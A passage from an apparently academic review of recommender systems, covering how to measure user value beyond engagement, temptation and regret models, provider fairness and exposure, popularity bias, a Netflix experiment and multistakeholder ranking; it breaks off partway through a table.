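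- It must not influence the other behaviours. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
- Once somebody presses it, the press must mean the same thing whatever came before. A press after opening the item has to be as strong a sign of low value as a press without opening it.

The calculation starts with some pattern of other behaviour, b, such as replying. The items that got this response are a mixture of valued and unvalued ones, so the rate at which people press the button on them is an average of the rates for the two groups. If we know the rate for each group, we can solve for the mixture:

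$$P(V=1 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b) - P(A=1 \mid b, V=0)}{P(A=1 \mid b, V=1) - P(A=1 \mid b, V=0)}$$

The first condition keeps the denominator from being zero. For Twitter, the assumption is that nobody presses the button on an item they value, so the first term in the denominator is zero. Suppose people press the button on 4% of the items they don't value and on 0.4% of the items they reply to. Then they don't value one in ten of the items they reply to, and the probability of value given a reply is 0.9.

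The 4% is hard to estimate because nobody can see the value of the items it describes. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 5% of the random notifications and 8% of the chosen ones, for example, the estimates would be that they open 5% of the notifications they don't value and 11% of those they do.

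The researchers call this step a heuristic that needs care. If the old algorithm was optimized for clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. The method would count those clicks as signs of value, so engagement could get back into the measure.

### What the model learned on Twitter

Milli and colleagues used three days of data on how millions of people responded to notifications such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". They drew a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. For example, a user has to open or click a notification before replying. At first they left out a link between opening a notification and pressing "See less often", because users could press the button without opening the notification. The table shows the estimated probability of value for several behaviours, before and after they added the link.

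| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Starting from an assumed 50% chance that the user values a notification, the first version of the model treated almost every kind of engagement as a bad sign. People often look at something before deciding that they want less of it, so clicks tended to occur together with presses of the button asking for less, and the model treated clicking as evidence of dislike. Adding a link between clicks and these presses to the model corrected this.

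The final model also captured combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. If someone opened the app from a notification and stayed a long time, the probability of value was 0.906. A long stay was much weaker evidence (0.641) when they were already in the app when they clicked, because the notification probably wasn't the reason they stayed.

These probabilities are more useful for comparing behaviours than as absolute levels, because the levels depend on the 50% starting assumption. Even the comparisons can change a lot, and adding a single link to the diagram moved long lingering from the weakest sign in the table to the strongest. Milli and colleagues had a sensible reason for adding the link, but they noticed the problem because the first results looked wrong to them.

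The high value the model assigns to lingering is also a concern. The anchor can only detect items that make people want less of the same. If someone stares at a trashy post for 15 seconds and never thinks of pressing the button to see fewer like it, the model counts this as evidence that they valued the post.

### Judging the measure, and who chooses the anchor

Milli and colleagues didn't report whether their measure raised engagement, since a measure of value that is meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. They turned instead to construct validity, the question of whether a measurement captures the thing it is supposed to capture. A standard handbook for educational and psychological tests lists five kinds of evidence, and they translated each into terms that fit a recommender:

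- **Content:** whether the available behaviours are rich enough. If a platform records only clicks, no formula will get much about value out of them.
- **Cognitive processes:** whether people act for the reasons the designer assumes. Twitter users sometimes "favorited" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite would have been a poor anchor.
- **Internal structure:** whether the results fit together as expected, such as a retweet counting for more than a click.
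- **Relations with other variables:** whether the measure predicts what people say they value in a survey, and doesn't vary with, say, the sex or race of the author.
- **Consequences:** what happens when a platform uses the measure. If more people complain or leave, something is wrong with it.

They tested only the internal structure. This showed that the model had learned a plausible ordering of behaviours, but it is a weak test because designers could have written a similar ordering by hand. We would learn much more from the comparison with a survey.

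Satisfaction surveys reach few users, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The anchor method is partly a response to these problems, because people press the button while using the service as usual, and the model applies what it learns from a few presses to everyone's behaviour. But button presses can be biased too. The calculation works only if people dismiss different kinds of unwanted item at similar rates. If they often dismiss political posts they disagree with but rarely dismiss dull ones, the model will overrate dull posts. If most of the people who linger longest don't know the button exists, lingering will look valuable because they never press it.

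Another objection is that the designer chooses the anchor and so decides what value means. Milli and colleagues agree, but consider this an advantage because it forces the designer to think about what value means. Designers already make such choices when they set weights for likes and replies, and one anchor is easier to debate than dozens of weights. That seems right about the anchor, but the designer also chooses the diagram and assumes how many of the random notifications people valued, and outsiders are less likely to notice those choices.

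### Whether people come back

Anchors and surveys both require users to do something. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to infer value from when people return. It builds on the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the reflective self alone decides whether to visit. It also allows impulse to bring people back, but assumes that the effect of impulse wears off sooner than the effect of value.

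Their model is a Hawkes process, a way of describing events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( \alpha^1_{t'} \beta^1 e^{-\beta^1 (t-t')} + \alpha^2_{t'} \beta^2 e^{-\beta^2 (t-t')} \right)$$

The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier session caused. Each past session, at time t′, adds an impulsive effect (marked 1) and a useful one (marked 2). The α values are the average number of extra visits the session directly causes through each effect. They depend on how well the content matched the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. The β values set how fast the effects fade, and the model requires $\beta^1$ to be larger than $\beta^2$, so the impulsive effect fades faster.

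Agarwal and colleagues set the two rates to 4 and 1 in most of their experiments. If we measure time in days, a return due to impulse comes after 6 hours on average and a return due to usefulness after 24. The timing could therefore distinguish two sessions that cause the same number of extra visits. The researchers prove that, with enough data, the platform can identify both sets of tastes from the timing. It can then rank items by the reflective set alone.

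Agarwal and colleagues tested this only on data generated from the model itself. Once the platform had learned the tastes, ranking by usefulness reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the two tastes combined, which stood in for engagement, lowered utility to almost half that level when the tastes conflicted even slightly. The method could not separate the tastes when the two effects faded at the same speed.

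The method also needs a lot of data. To study the effect of fading speeds, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. That is about a million sessions, more than any real person would have with an app. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but that requires knowing who is alike before learning what they value.

The proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real recommenders routinely respond to recent visits. The link between usefulness and return can also fail. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever they experience. The dating site has the opposite problem, because its most successful users never return. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the assumptions won't hold exactly, but expect return times to be, on average,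 a better guide to usefulness than engagement. That is plausible for a news or video service, but nobody can confirm it from simulated users.

Even with a perfect estimate of users' welfare, a platform must choose whether to maximize the benefit of each session or the total benefit over a longer period, such as a year. The two can differ because a fairly useful item that is also fairly moreish (it leaves users wanting more) may bring a user back more often, and so do more good in total than a more useful item. A platform could use this reasoning to justify a good deal of moreish content.

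### Temptation, and what else the user might do

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) open *Recommendation and Temptation* with an example of the opposite failure, where recommending what is good for people doesn't help them because they don't watch it. One of them joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later.

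In their model each item has two properties for a given user. Enrichment, u, is what the user really wants to get out of it, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

$$\lambda^C u + (1-\lambda^C)\, v$$

The weight $\lambda^C$ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is low, the user's choice depends mostly on temptation. The options include anything the user could do off the platform. In this invented example, $\lambda^C$ is 0.25 and the platform can recommend one item.

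| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Elsewhere: scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Elsewhere: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

If the alternative is another app, a user who is recommended the documentary will scroll there instead and get an enrichment of 1. The platform should recommend the science show, which the user will watch for an enrichment of 5. If the alternative is studying, recommending the science show does harm, because the user will watch it instead of studying, which has an enrichment of 9. The platform should then recommend either nothing or the documentary, which the user will pass over to study. Adding cat videos to the list hurts the user in both cases. In ordinary recommender theory, an extra suggestion does no harm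 because users are assumed to be able to ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment, the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round. With some simplifying assumptions, this is

$$P(\text{choose } i)\, u_i + \bigl(1-P(\text{choose } i)\bigr)\, \bar{u}_o$$

where $\bar{u}_o$ is the average enrichment of the alternatives. A recommendation therefore helps only if the item is better for the user than what they would otherwise do.

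The method estimates the two properties by comparing ratings with choices. It assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating involves more reflection. An item that people often choose but rate poorly therefore counts as tempting. The platform also has to know how good the alternatives are on average, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to find out. They also assume that an alternative's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score, which is awkward because enrichment is part of that score.

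In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method beat ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. When the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from the worse alternatives. This supports the limited defence that engagement can serve users on a platform that mostly offers good things and competes with bad ones. When the alternatives were better, ranking by clicks or ratings mostly lowered users' enrichment by keeping them from those alternatives.

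The researchers also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but had to simulate what the site had recommended and how people had chosen. They treated the ratings as pure enrichment and then tested their method in a simulation built from their own model. The method did best there too, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on a real service. They also say the model suits Netflix or YouTube better than a social feed, where people see a post almost as soon as the platform recommends it and never really choose it.

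### Regret about a trip

The harm from a bad recommendation is especially clear in travel, because someone who crosses town for a disappointing restaurant has wasted the trip. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines a user's welfare as the benefit of an activity minus the cost of getting there. It proposes two tests that a suggestion might have to pass before the system shows it.

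The positive-utility test requires the chance that the trip leaves the user no worse off to be above a threshold α. The regret test requires the expected loss compared with the best available activity to be below a limit. For activity k and user i, that loss is

$$R_{ik} = \max_j U_{ij} - U_{ik}$$

Suppose a restaurant is worth 10 to someone and the trip there subtracts 4, while a nearby café is worth 8 and the trip subtracts 1. The restaurant passes the positive-utility test because its net value is 6, but the café's net value is 7, so choosing the restaurant produces a regret of 1.

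The researchers simulated 250 car drivers in an artificial city. The recommender learned from the drivers' feedback for 59 days, and the results are from day 60.

| Policy | Average net value of a trip | Trips that left the user worse off than not going | Users worse off than with no recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
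| Positive-utility test (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret test | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender harmed 39.7% of people and helped 43.8%, and its average gain was smaller than the variation between runs of the simulation. The regret test cut the share of people harmed by about a fifth and closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge. Part of this improvement came from making fewer recommendations, but a test that is too strict removes the benefit. With α at 0.9 or more, the system never recommended anything.

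Regret in this formula is a calculated loss that the user may never feel, since someone who has never heard of the café won't regret missing it. The formula also compares the suggestion with the best activity in the city, which few people would have found on their own, so a strict limit could block a suggestion that is better than what the user would have done otherwise. In practice, the recommender estimates regret from its own list of candidates, so it can't account for a good place that only the user knows.

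The drivers' preferences are invented as well. The ranking of the policies stayed the same under 34 of 35 changes to the assumptions. This is reassuring about the simulation, but it can't show that real travellers behave this way. A real service would have to learn travel costs and tastes from data it may not collect or that people may not want to share.

### Whose judgment should count?

Most of these methods favour considered judgments over impulsive choices, but considered judgments can be wrong. The person who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD may have been mistaken about wanting to see it, in which case not watching it was the right choice. Anwar and colleagues cite research on another DVD service, Quickflix, that found a similar gap between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them. People may queue films they think they ought to like.

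Anwar and colleagues say that they take no position on what enrichment is. This makes their model flexible, but it also means that anything that affects ratings more than choices counts as enrichment. If people rate serious films highly to seem cultured, the model will treat serious films as enriching. A platform could partly guard against this by asking for ratings at different times, since an opinion that someone still holds a month later is probably more sincere, but it would still be relying on users' reflective judgments to check those same judgments.

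Paternalism is a more serious worry. If a platform hides cat videos from someone who would happily choose them, it replaces that person's choice with its own view of what is good for them. Anwar and colleagues reply that they impose no outside moral standard and only follow wishes that temptation obscures. They compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. They also argue that every recommender has to serve either the wishes people act on or the wishes they endorse, so ranking by clicks also means choosing between them.

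That last argument is strong, because a platform has to put something at the top of the screen, and a ranking that exploits impulse is no more neutral than one that resists it. But the argument supports welfare targets only where the platform's estimates are reasonably good. If the model misclassifies harmless fun as temptation, the user loses something they wanted and gets nothing in return.

Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start, and predict that users would always choose the one that serves their considered goals. This is true almost by definition in their model, which assumes that the reflective self chooses. In practice, far more people may keep a setting that is already on than turn it on themselves, as with Meta's option to hide like counts, so a choice at sign-up might mostly reflect the platform's default. Letting people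 try both versions and switch whenever they liked would be fairer, though some of the switching would be impulsive too.

Anyone who relies on an objective list needs a different defence. If a service promotes documentaries because knowledge is good for people, whatever they want, it has to argue that knowledge does benefit them and that it is entitled to act on that view, since it can't claim to be following their deeper wishes.

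## What do providers gain or lose from recommendations?

A user who dislikes a recommendation can scroll past it or search for something else, but a provider has few such options. Burke (2017) points out in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* that providers are passive. They have to wait for users whom their items would suit, and such users may rarely come along. For a new seller on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, being recommended may determine whether anyone sees the shop.

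What a provider hopes to get from that place varies. For musicians, Burke and colleagues list money and recognition as goals, and royalties, exposure, listeners' feedback and inclusion in playlists as ways to measure them. They also sketch a measure of whether a streaming service helps an artist build an audience. The artist's existing audience, A, is everyone who played the artist's songs more than some minimum number of times in the past month. The measure is

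$$m = \frac{n}{|A|}$$

where n is the number of people outside that audience who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. Suppose a new band has 200 regular listeners and recommendations bring it 50 such people, while a star has 2 million and gains 100,000. The band scores 0.25 and the star 0.05. The star has little reason to worry, because most people already know the music, but a score of 0.05 would be bad news for the band.

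The measure ignores recommendations to existing fans and to people who skip the song, neither of which builds an audience. It is still a short-term proxy, since someone who hears one song to the end may never play another by that artist. Researchers also rarely have the data to calculate anything like it. Burke and colleagues note that the usual public datasets contain little or no information about anyone but users, so most research on providers measures exposure instead.

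### How a small difference in relevance becomes a large one in exposure

People look at the top of a list much more than the bottom, so exposure has to take account of position. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, use the standard formula:

$$E(d,n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \, \mathbf{1}(\pi_i[j] = d)$$

Here d is an item, n is the number of lists the system has shown, k is the number of positions people look at, and $p_j$ is the chance that a user looks at position j. The last term is 1 if list i has item d in position j, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the chances that users looked at the item.

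In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) give the example of a freelance hiring site that ranks four workers by their estimated relevance to a job.

| Position | Worker | Estimated relevance | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | 0.90 | 0.125 |
| 4 | D | 0.89 | 0.0625 |

Worker D's score is about 3% lower than worker A's, but over 1,000 searches like this one, employers would look at A 500 times and at D about 63 times, an eighth as often. All four workers in the example are equally suitable, and their scores differ only because of bias in the historical data. Accurate scores wouldn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) explains that a list has to put tied items in some order, and that this order can turn a small difference in value into a large difference in what providers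 earn.

Equity of attention is a common standard of fairness. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) defines it as attention in proportion to relevance, added up over many lists. The four positions in the example have a total exposure of 0.9375. Dividing it in proportion to the scores would give A about 0.238 and D about 0.230 per search. No single list can divide exposure this way, so the system would have to vary the order from one search to the next.

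### When exposure is worth little

All of this assumes that exposure is good for providers, but the same exposure can benefit them by different amounts. Suppose the rental service shows films A and C to 1,000 users each. On the earlier figures, film A gets 500 rentals, of which the recommendation caused 100, while film C gets 200, of which it caused 180. Measuring only exposure would miss that the large studio gets more rentals and that the independent gains more from being shown.

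Patro and colleagues describe a case in which equal exposure hides discrimination. Two employers each see a list of three workers, and the chances that they look at the three positions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first list has a red worker on top and two blue workers below, and the second has a blue worker on top and two red workers below. Across both lists, each group has a total exposure of 1. But suppose the second employer is prejudiced against blue workers and skips the top worker. The two red workers then get the attention meant for the first and second positions, which raises the red group's total to 1.5 and lowers the blue group's to 0.4.

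Research with people also provides some evidence of this problem. Patro and colleagues cite a survey-based study of online hiring in which Sühr and colleagues found that the effectiveness of rankings designed for fair exposure depended substantially on the job description and the candidates' profiles.

The value of exposure also depends on when a provider gets it. In another of Patro and colleagues' examples, two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. One gets the top place (an exposure of 0.6) in the first hour and the second place (0.4) in the next, and the other gets the reverse. Their total exposure is equal, but readers' interest has halved by the second hour. Weighting exposure by interest gives the first agency 0.8 and the second 0.7.

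Li and colleagues build such differences into their measure. They calculate a provider's income from each list as

$$\text{income} = \text{exposure} \times \mu$$

where μ is the expected income from one unit of exposure to this kind of user at this moment. "Income" here can mean sales, orders or any other measurable benefit. A restaurant's μ would be high when hungry people are nearby and low in the middle of the afternoon. In tests that combined standard ranking datasets with patterns from real advertising and shopping records, a ranking method designed around income distributed it more fairly than methods adapted from exposure fairness. These tests were partly synthetic, and a real platform would have to estimate μ for every provider, often without seeing what the provider earns.

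The formula also requires μ to be zero or more, so exposure can be worthless but never harmful. That seems too optimistic, because a restaurant recommended to people who dislike its food may get bad reviews, and the recommender may lower its estimate of a song's appeal if many listeners skip it. Providers also differ in what they want from exposure. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that providers benefit equally from exposure of each of their items. A studio might gladly trade some of an old film's exposure for more exposure of a new one.

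One reasonable defence of counting exposure is that the platform controls where an item appears but not whether anyone buys it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes many measures of provider fairness as attempts to ensure a fair opportunity to benefit. On this view, the platform owes a provider a chance to be found, and the rest is up to the provider and the user. The prejudiced employer is a serious problem for this defence, because the blue worker at the top of the list had no real opportunity. Exposure is best understood as something a provider needs in order to benefit. A provider with no exposure is almost certainly losing out, but two providers with equal exposure may benefit by very different amounts.

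### What artists and creators say

Researchers usually decide how to measure what providers gain or lose without asking them. For *What Is Fair?* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed musicians about streaming services. The musicians talked about reaching an audience, but also about transparency, popularity bias, new and local music, and the balance between men and women. They wanted female artists to get more exposure, but disagreed on some other questions about what a fair platform should do.

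A formula that gives every item exposure in proportion to its relevance would leave several of these concerns unaddressed. It takes the relevance scores as neutral, but someone worried about the balance between men and women may think the listening history behind the scores is itself unfair. It also doesn't explain to artists why they rank where they do. Interviews can reveal such concerns but can't show how common each one is among the many people who upload music.

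Burke and colleagues point out that providers who understand a ranking can manipulate it, for instance by misdescribing their items, which gives platforms a reason to keep it secret. They describe how to share results with providers without encouraging manipulation as an open research question. But even when rankings are secret, providers guess how they work. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Choi and colleagues in which creators reported putting what they believed the algorithm favoured ahead of their own creative intentions. For these creators, one harm of recommendations is making work they would rather not make, and this would be a loss even if their exposure went up.

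### Why popular items get more than their share

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to show popular items more often than their popularity justifies. It arises partly from common methods such as item-based collaborative filtering, which looks for items that the same people have rated in similar ways. If thousands of people have rated a blockbuster, the system can compare it with almost every other film, but if only six have rated a documentary, the system has very little evidence about who else would like it. It therefore tends to recommend the blockbuster even to users who would have preferred the documentary.

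The recommendations then produce more data of the same kind. People watch and rate what the system shows them, so the blockbuster gains more ratings and the documentary stays obscure. Some of the imbalance comes from outside the system, since famous singers had large audiences before streaming existed. But the feedback loop can widen an early lead. Patro and colleagues warn that a lack of early exposure could threaten small providers' survival.

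Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, measured this bias in four well-known methods, using a public collection of a million film ratings. The 111 most popular films, less than 3% of the total, had received just over 20% of the ratings. Item-based collaborative filtering recommended only these films. A related method that compares users instead of items gave them 99% of its recommendations, and the other two methods gave them 64% and 74%. The item-based method recommended almost nothing but hits even to users who mostly watched obscure films.

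Abdollahpouri counted directors as the providers and found that films by three of them, less than 0.4% of all the directors, made up half of the item-based method's recommendations. The bias seemed weaker on a music dataset in which listening was less concentrated, which supports the idea that the bias comes largely from the data. *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation* (2020) likewise found that skewed data can lead to unfair exposure for artists with different levels of popularity.

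These were offline tests of fairly old methods, so they can't show how biased a modern service is. They also don't settle how much exposure a less popular director should get. One of Abdollahpouri's measures compares each provider group's share of recommendations with its share of past ratings. Another gives higher scores to systems that spread recommendations evenly across groups, whatever their popularity. Under the first measure, a system does well if it gives the most popular group exactly the 20% of recommendations that matches its share of ratings. But such a system would also give newcomers almost nothing, since they have hardly any ratings yet.

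### What happened when Netflix improved its recommender

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this bias can change as recommenders get better. The experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for a control group at the start. The other group received every improvement Netflix released during the test, such as new ways of training the ranking model and different weights on users' actions. Netflix didn't design any of these changes to favour titles of a particular popularity.

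The researchers ranked titles by how often people played them and called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail, and the bottom 50% the long tail. In the group with the improved recommender, both recommendations and plays shifted from superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share barely changed. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of the total, so a lower number means viewing is more evenly spread.

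| Measure | Change compared with the frozen recommender |
| --- | --- |
| Concentration of recommendations | -5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | -1.2% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

These changes are small, but they came from about two months of routine work on a system that Netflix had been improving for two decades. The earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated that going back to a ten-year-old method would cut days with a play by 4%, which is about 20 times the new gain.

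Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. When the recommender can't predict what a user would like best, it recommends a superstar. A better recommender needs less data to identify a good match, so it does this less often. Superstars have little to gain, because the system already recommends them to the people who like them most. Long-tail titles also gain little, because they still have too little data and few users would like them best. Middle-tail titles benefit because they have enough data for the better recommender to match them with users the old one missed.

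Users played more titles and watched more of them for at least half an hour, but the share of plays that lasted that long fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. The researchers suggest that the better recommender led people to try additional titles they liked a little less than their first choices.

Niche products lost share in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment at an online retailer, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Netflix result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar tested how a particular recommender affected what people bought, while Netflix compared a good recommender with a slightly better one. A recommender could concentrate viewing on hits when a service first introduces it and then spread viewing out as it improves. The Netflix experiment doesn't show whether the improved system still favours superstars more than it should.

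The study is even weaker evidence about whether providers are better off. It counts plays, but doesn't cover the contracts with Netflix that determine how much a studio earns from an extra play. It also groups titles rather than the companies behind them, so the gains in the middle tail could have gone to many small producers or to a few large studios with many moderately popular shows. Studios whose films Netflix declined to carry don't appear in the data.

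All the researchers were Netflix employees during the project. That is no reason to doubt the basic result, since the design is strong and few outsiders could run such a test. But the researchers mainly discuss what the shift means for platforms, which may now gain more from investing in middle-tail titles. The people who make these titles could also benefit if Netflix responds by buying more of them or paying more for them. Testing this would require data on fees, renewals and commissions.

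### Providers who adapt to the ranking

Many providers try to influence what the system recommends, either by paying for sponsored places or by exploiting the rules. A rule meant to be fair to items can reward a provider for cheating. Patro and colleagues describe a system that recommends one item at a time and gives every relevant item an equal share of exposure. If two providers have two relevant items each, each provider gets 50% of the exposure. If one of them secretly lists a copy of one of its items, each of the five items gets 20%, and that provider's share rises to 60%.

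Fans can also help an emerging artist gain exposure. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies how they can do this together by changing the playlists from which a music recommender learns. Whether this is manipulation or a fair response to popularity bias is debatable. The fans do like the artist, but they arrange their playlists to influence the system, and artists without organised fans may be recommended less as a result.

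More importantly, recommendations affect what providers choose to make, and competition between providers can help or harm users. In an invented example where it helps, two studios each decide whether to make a comedy or a documentary. Of 100 users, 60 want only comedies and 40 want only documentaries, and the recommender sends each user to a suitable film. If both studios make comedies, they get 30 viewers each. Either could get 40 by switching to a documentary, so one switches and every user finds something to watch.

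Now suppose that 70 users want comedies and 30 want documentaries. If two studios both make comedies, each gets 35 viewers, and one that switched to a documentary would get only 30. Both therefore make comedies, and 30 users get nothing they like. Popularity bias can keep a niche film from being made even when its potential audience is large enough to make switching worthwhile. If the split is 60 to 40, each comedy gets 30 viewers and a documentary could get 40. But if the recommender finds only half of the documentary's potential audience, a studio that switches gets 20, so neither will switch.

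Yao and colleagues studied this problem more generally in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023). In their model, creators compete for engagement and learn over time what works, while the platform shows each user the K items that match best. They proved that competition can reduce users' total welfare by only a limited share. The loss is small if the platform shows each user a reasonable number of items and users' choices involve some randomness. A longer list helps because a studio that makes the tenth comedy has to share its viewers with nine others.

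This result is reassuring for platforms that rank by relevance, but it depends on relevance being a good measure of what users value. If a ranking instead rewards posts that provoke people or keep them looking at the screen, creators will compete to make such posts, and users will gain little from being better matched with them. The theorem also covers only users' welfare, so it leaves out what a creator loses by giving up documentaries to make comedies.

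### Letting users choose another recommender

Niche providers that do badly under one recommender might do better under another. Several researchers have proposed separating the recommender from the platform, so that users can choose among competing systems for the same catalogue. McKinnie and colleagues simulated this with public film ratings from 6,040 users. They treated horror as the niche because it was the favourite genre of only 1.47% of users. All users started with a general recommender and could switch to one that specialised in horror if their recommendations were poor enough.

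The simulation also compared four rules for what happens to a user's data after a switch. The old recommender may keep the data or have to delete it, and the new one may or may not receive it. The table shows total clicks on films from horror studios and from all other studios.

| Rule | Old recommender keeps the data | New recommender receives it | Clicks for horror studios | Clicks for other studios |
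| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No choice of recommender | – | – | 68 | 13,712 |
| Algorithm-specific | Yes | No | 286 | 12,719 |
| Cold start | No | No | 298 | 15,320 |
| User ownership | No | Yes | 550 | 14,193 |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | 660 | 14,994 |

Horror studios got at least four times as many clicks under each of the four rules, and nearly ten times as many when both recommenders could use all the data. Horror fans' satisfaction also roughly doubled. The other studios lost clicks under only one rule.

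An earlier version of the simulation had found substantial losses for the other studios. McKinnie and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier version measured exposure, so a comedy studio gained whenever the system showed its film to a horror fan. Exposure can mislead, because the studio looked worse off when horror fans left, even though they had rarely clicked on its films.

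*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, had less encouraging results. It tested three recommendation methods on data about films, books and video games, with five runs of each combination. Niche providers gained in 23 of the 36 combinations of dataset, method and data rule, with changes ranging from a 63% loss to a 357% gain. Both extremes came from the film data under the universal-profile rule, but with different recommendation methods. The researchers found no consistent pattern in which data rule was best for providers.

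Other providers lost clicks in 34 of the 36 combinations, by up to 35%, so their losses did not stay as small as in the first simulation. The benefit to niche providers also depended on how badly they had been doing. For books, the niche was fantasy, which made up about a third of the catalogue. Fantasy providers were already doing about as well as the others, and they lost clicks in 10 of 12 cases.

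Some of the gains follow from how the researchers set up the simulation. The specialised recommender in the follow-up could show only items from the niche genre, so any user who switched to it was bound to see more of them. The researchers also chose the niches in advance and assumed that somebody would build a recommender for each, but a recommender for a few hundred fans of one kind of video game might never earn enough to cover its costs. McKinnie and colleagues also warn that some specialised recommenders could become echo chambers that shut out most providers.

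## How can the interests of several parties be combined in one ranking?

A marketplace needs sellers to attract buyers and buyers to attract sellers, so it can fail if either group leaves. Economists call such a business a two-sided market, or a multisided platform if it serves more than two groups. Abdollahpouri and colleagues use the definition from the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, that a market is two-sided if the number of transactions depends on how the platform divides its charges between the two sides, not just on the total. OpenTable, a service for booking restaurant tables, charges the restaurant for each reservation and the diner nothing. If it charged diners instead, it would handle fewer reservations, even if it lowered its fee to restaurants.

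Recommendations rarely have a price, but a platform can still use them to favour one side. Suppose the film-rental service plans to give its free slot to film B, but the large studio behind films A and D threatens to withdraw its whole catalogue unless film A gets 100,000 showings a month. Film A earns the service 4 cents less per showing, so giving in costs 4,000 dollars a month. The service still gains if the studio's catalogue earns it more than that. Users lose about 7,000 rentals a month that they would have found worth their time, but they keep access to the studio's other films.

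Burke makes a similar point about job sites. Job seekers who get poor suggestions may move to a competitor, and so may companies whose vacancies the site seldom recommends. A site that ranks for only one side could therefore end up serving that side badly too.

This is a good reason for a platform to look after the parties it needs to keep, but it doesn't apply to anyone else. If an independent studio with one film made the same threat as the large studio, the service could safely ignore it.

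### Several objectives or several parties

Researchers were combining several goals in one ranking before they began to write about stakeholders. For example, a list of films can be accurate, varied and surprising, and improving one of these qualities often weakens another. In health apps, what a person wants to eat today may conflict with their long-term well-being. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out in their 2020 survey that most of this work still serves one party, the user.

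The mathematics is the same whether the goals belong to one party or to several, so it is easy to overlook who gains and who loses. When a user accepts a less accurate list for the sake of variety, the same person loses accuracy and gains variety. When the service shows film C instead of film B, users are worse off and the service benefits, so someone has to judge whether one party's gain justifies another's loss.

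Recommending one film to a group of friends falls between the two cases. The friends may disagree, but any compromise affects only them, whereas a platform's compromises can affect studios and users who have never dealt with one another. The survey suggests treating each group of friends as a single "super-user".

### Adding the interests up

The simplest way to combine interests is a weighted sum. For each of the four films, the table lists the platform's expected profit and the expected number of worthwhile rentals, both per showing. A rental is worthwhile if the renter later says it was worth their time. The last two columns show each number divided by the highest in its original column, so that both have a maximum of 1.

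| Film | Profit (US dollars) | Worthwhile rentals | Profit, scaled | Worthwhile rentals, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
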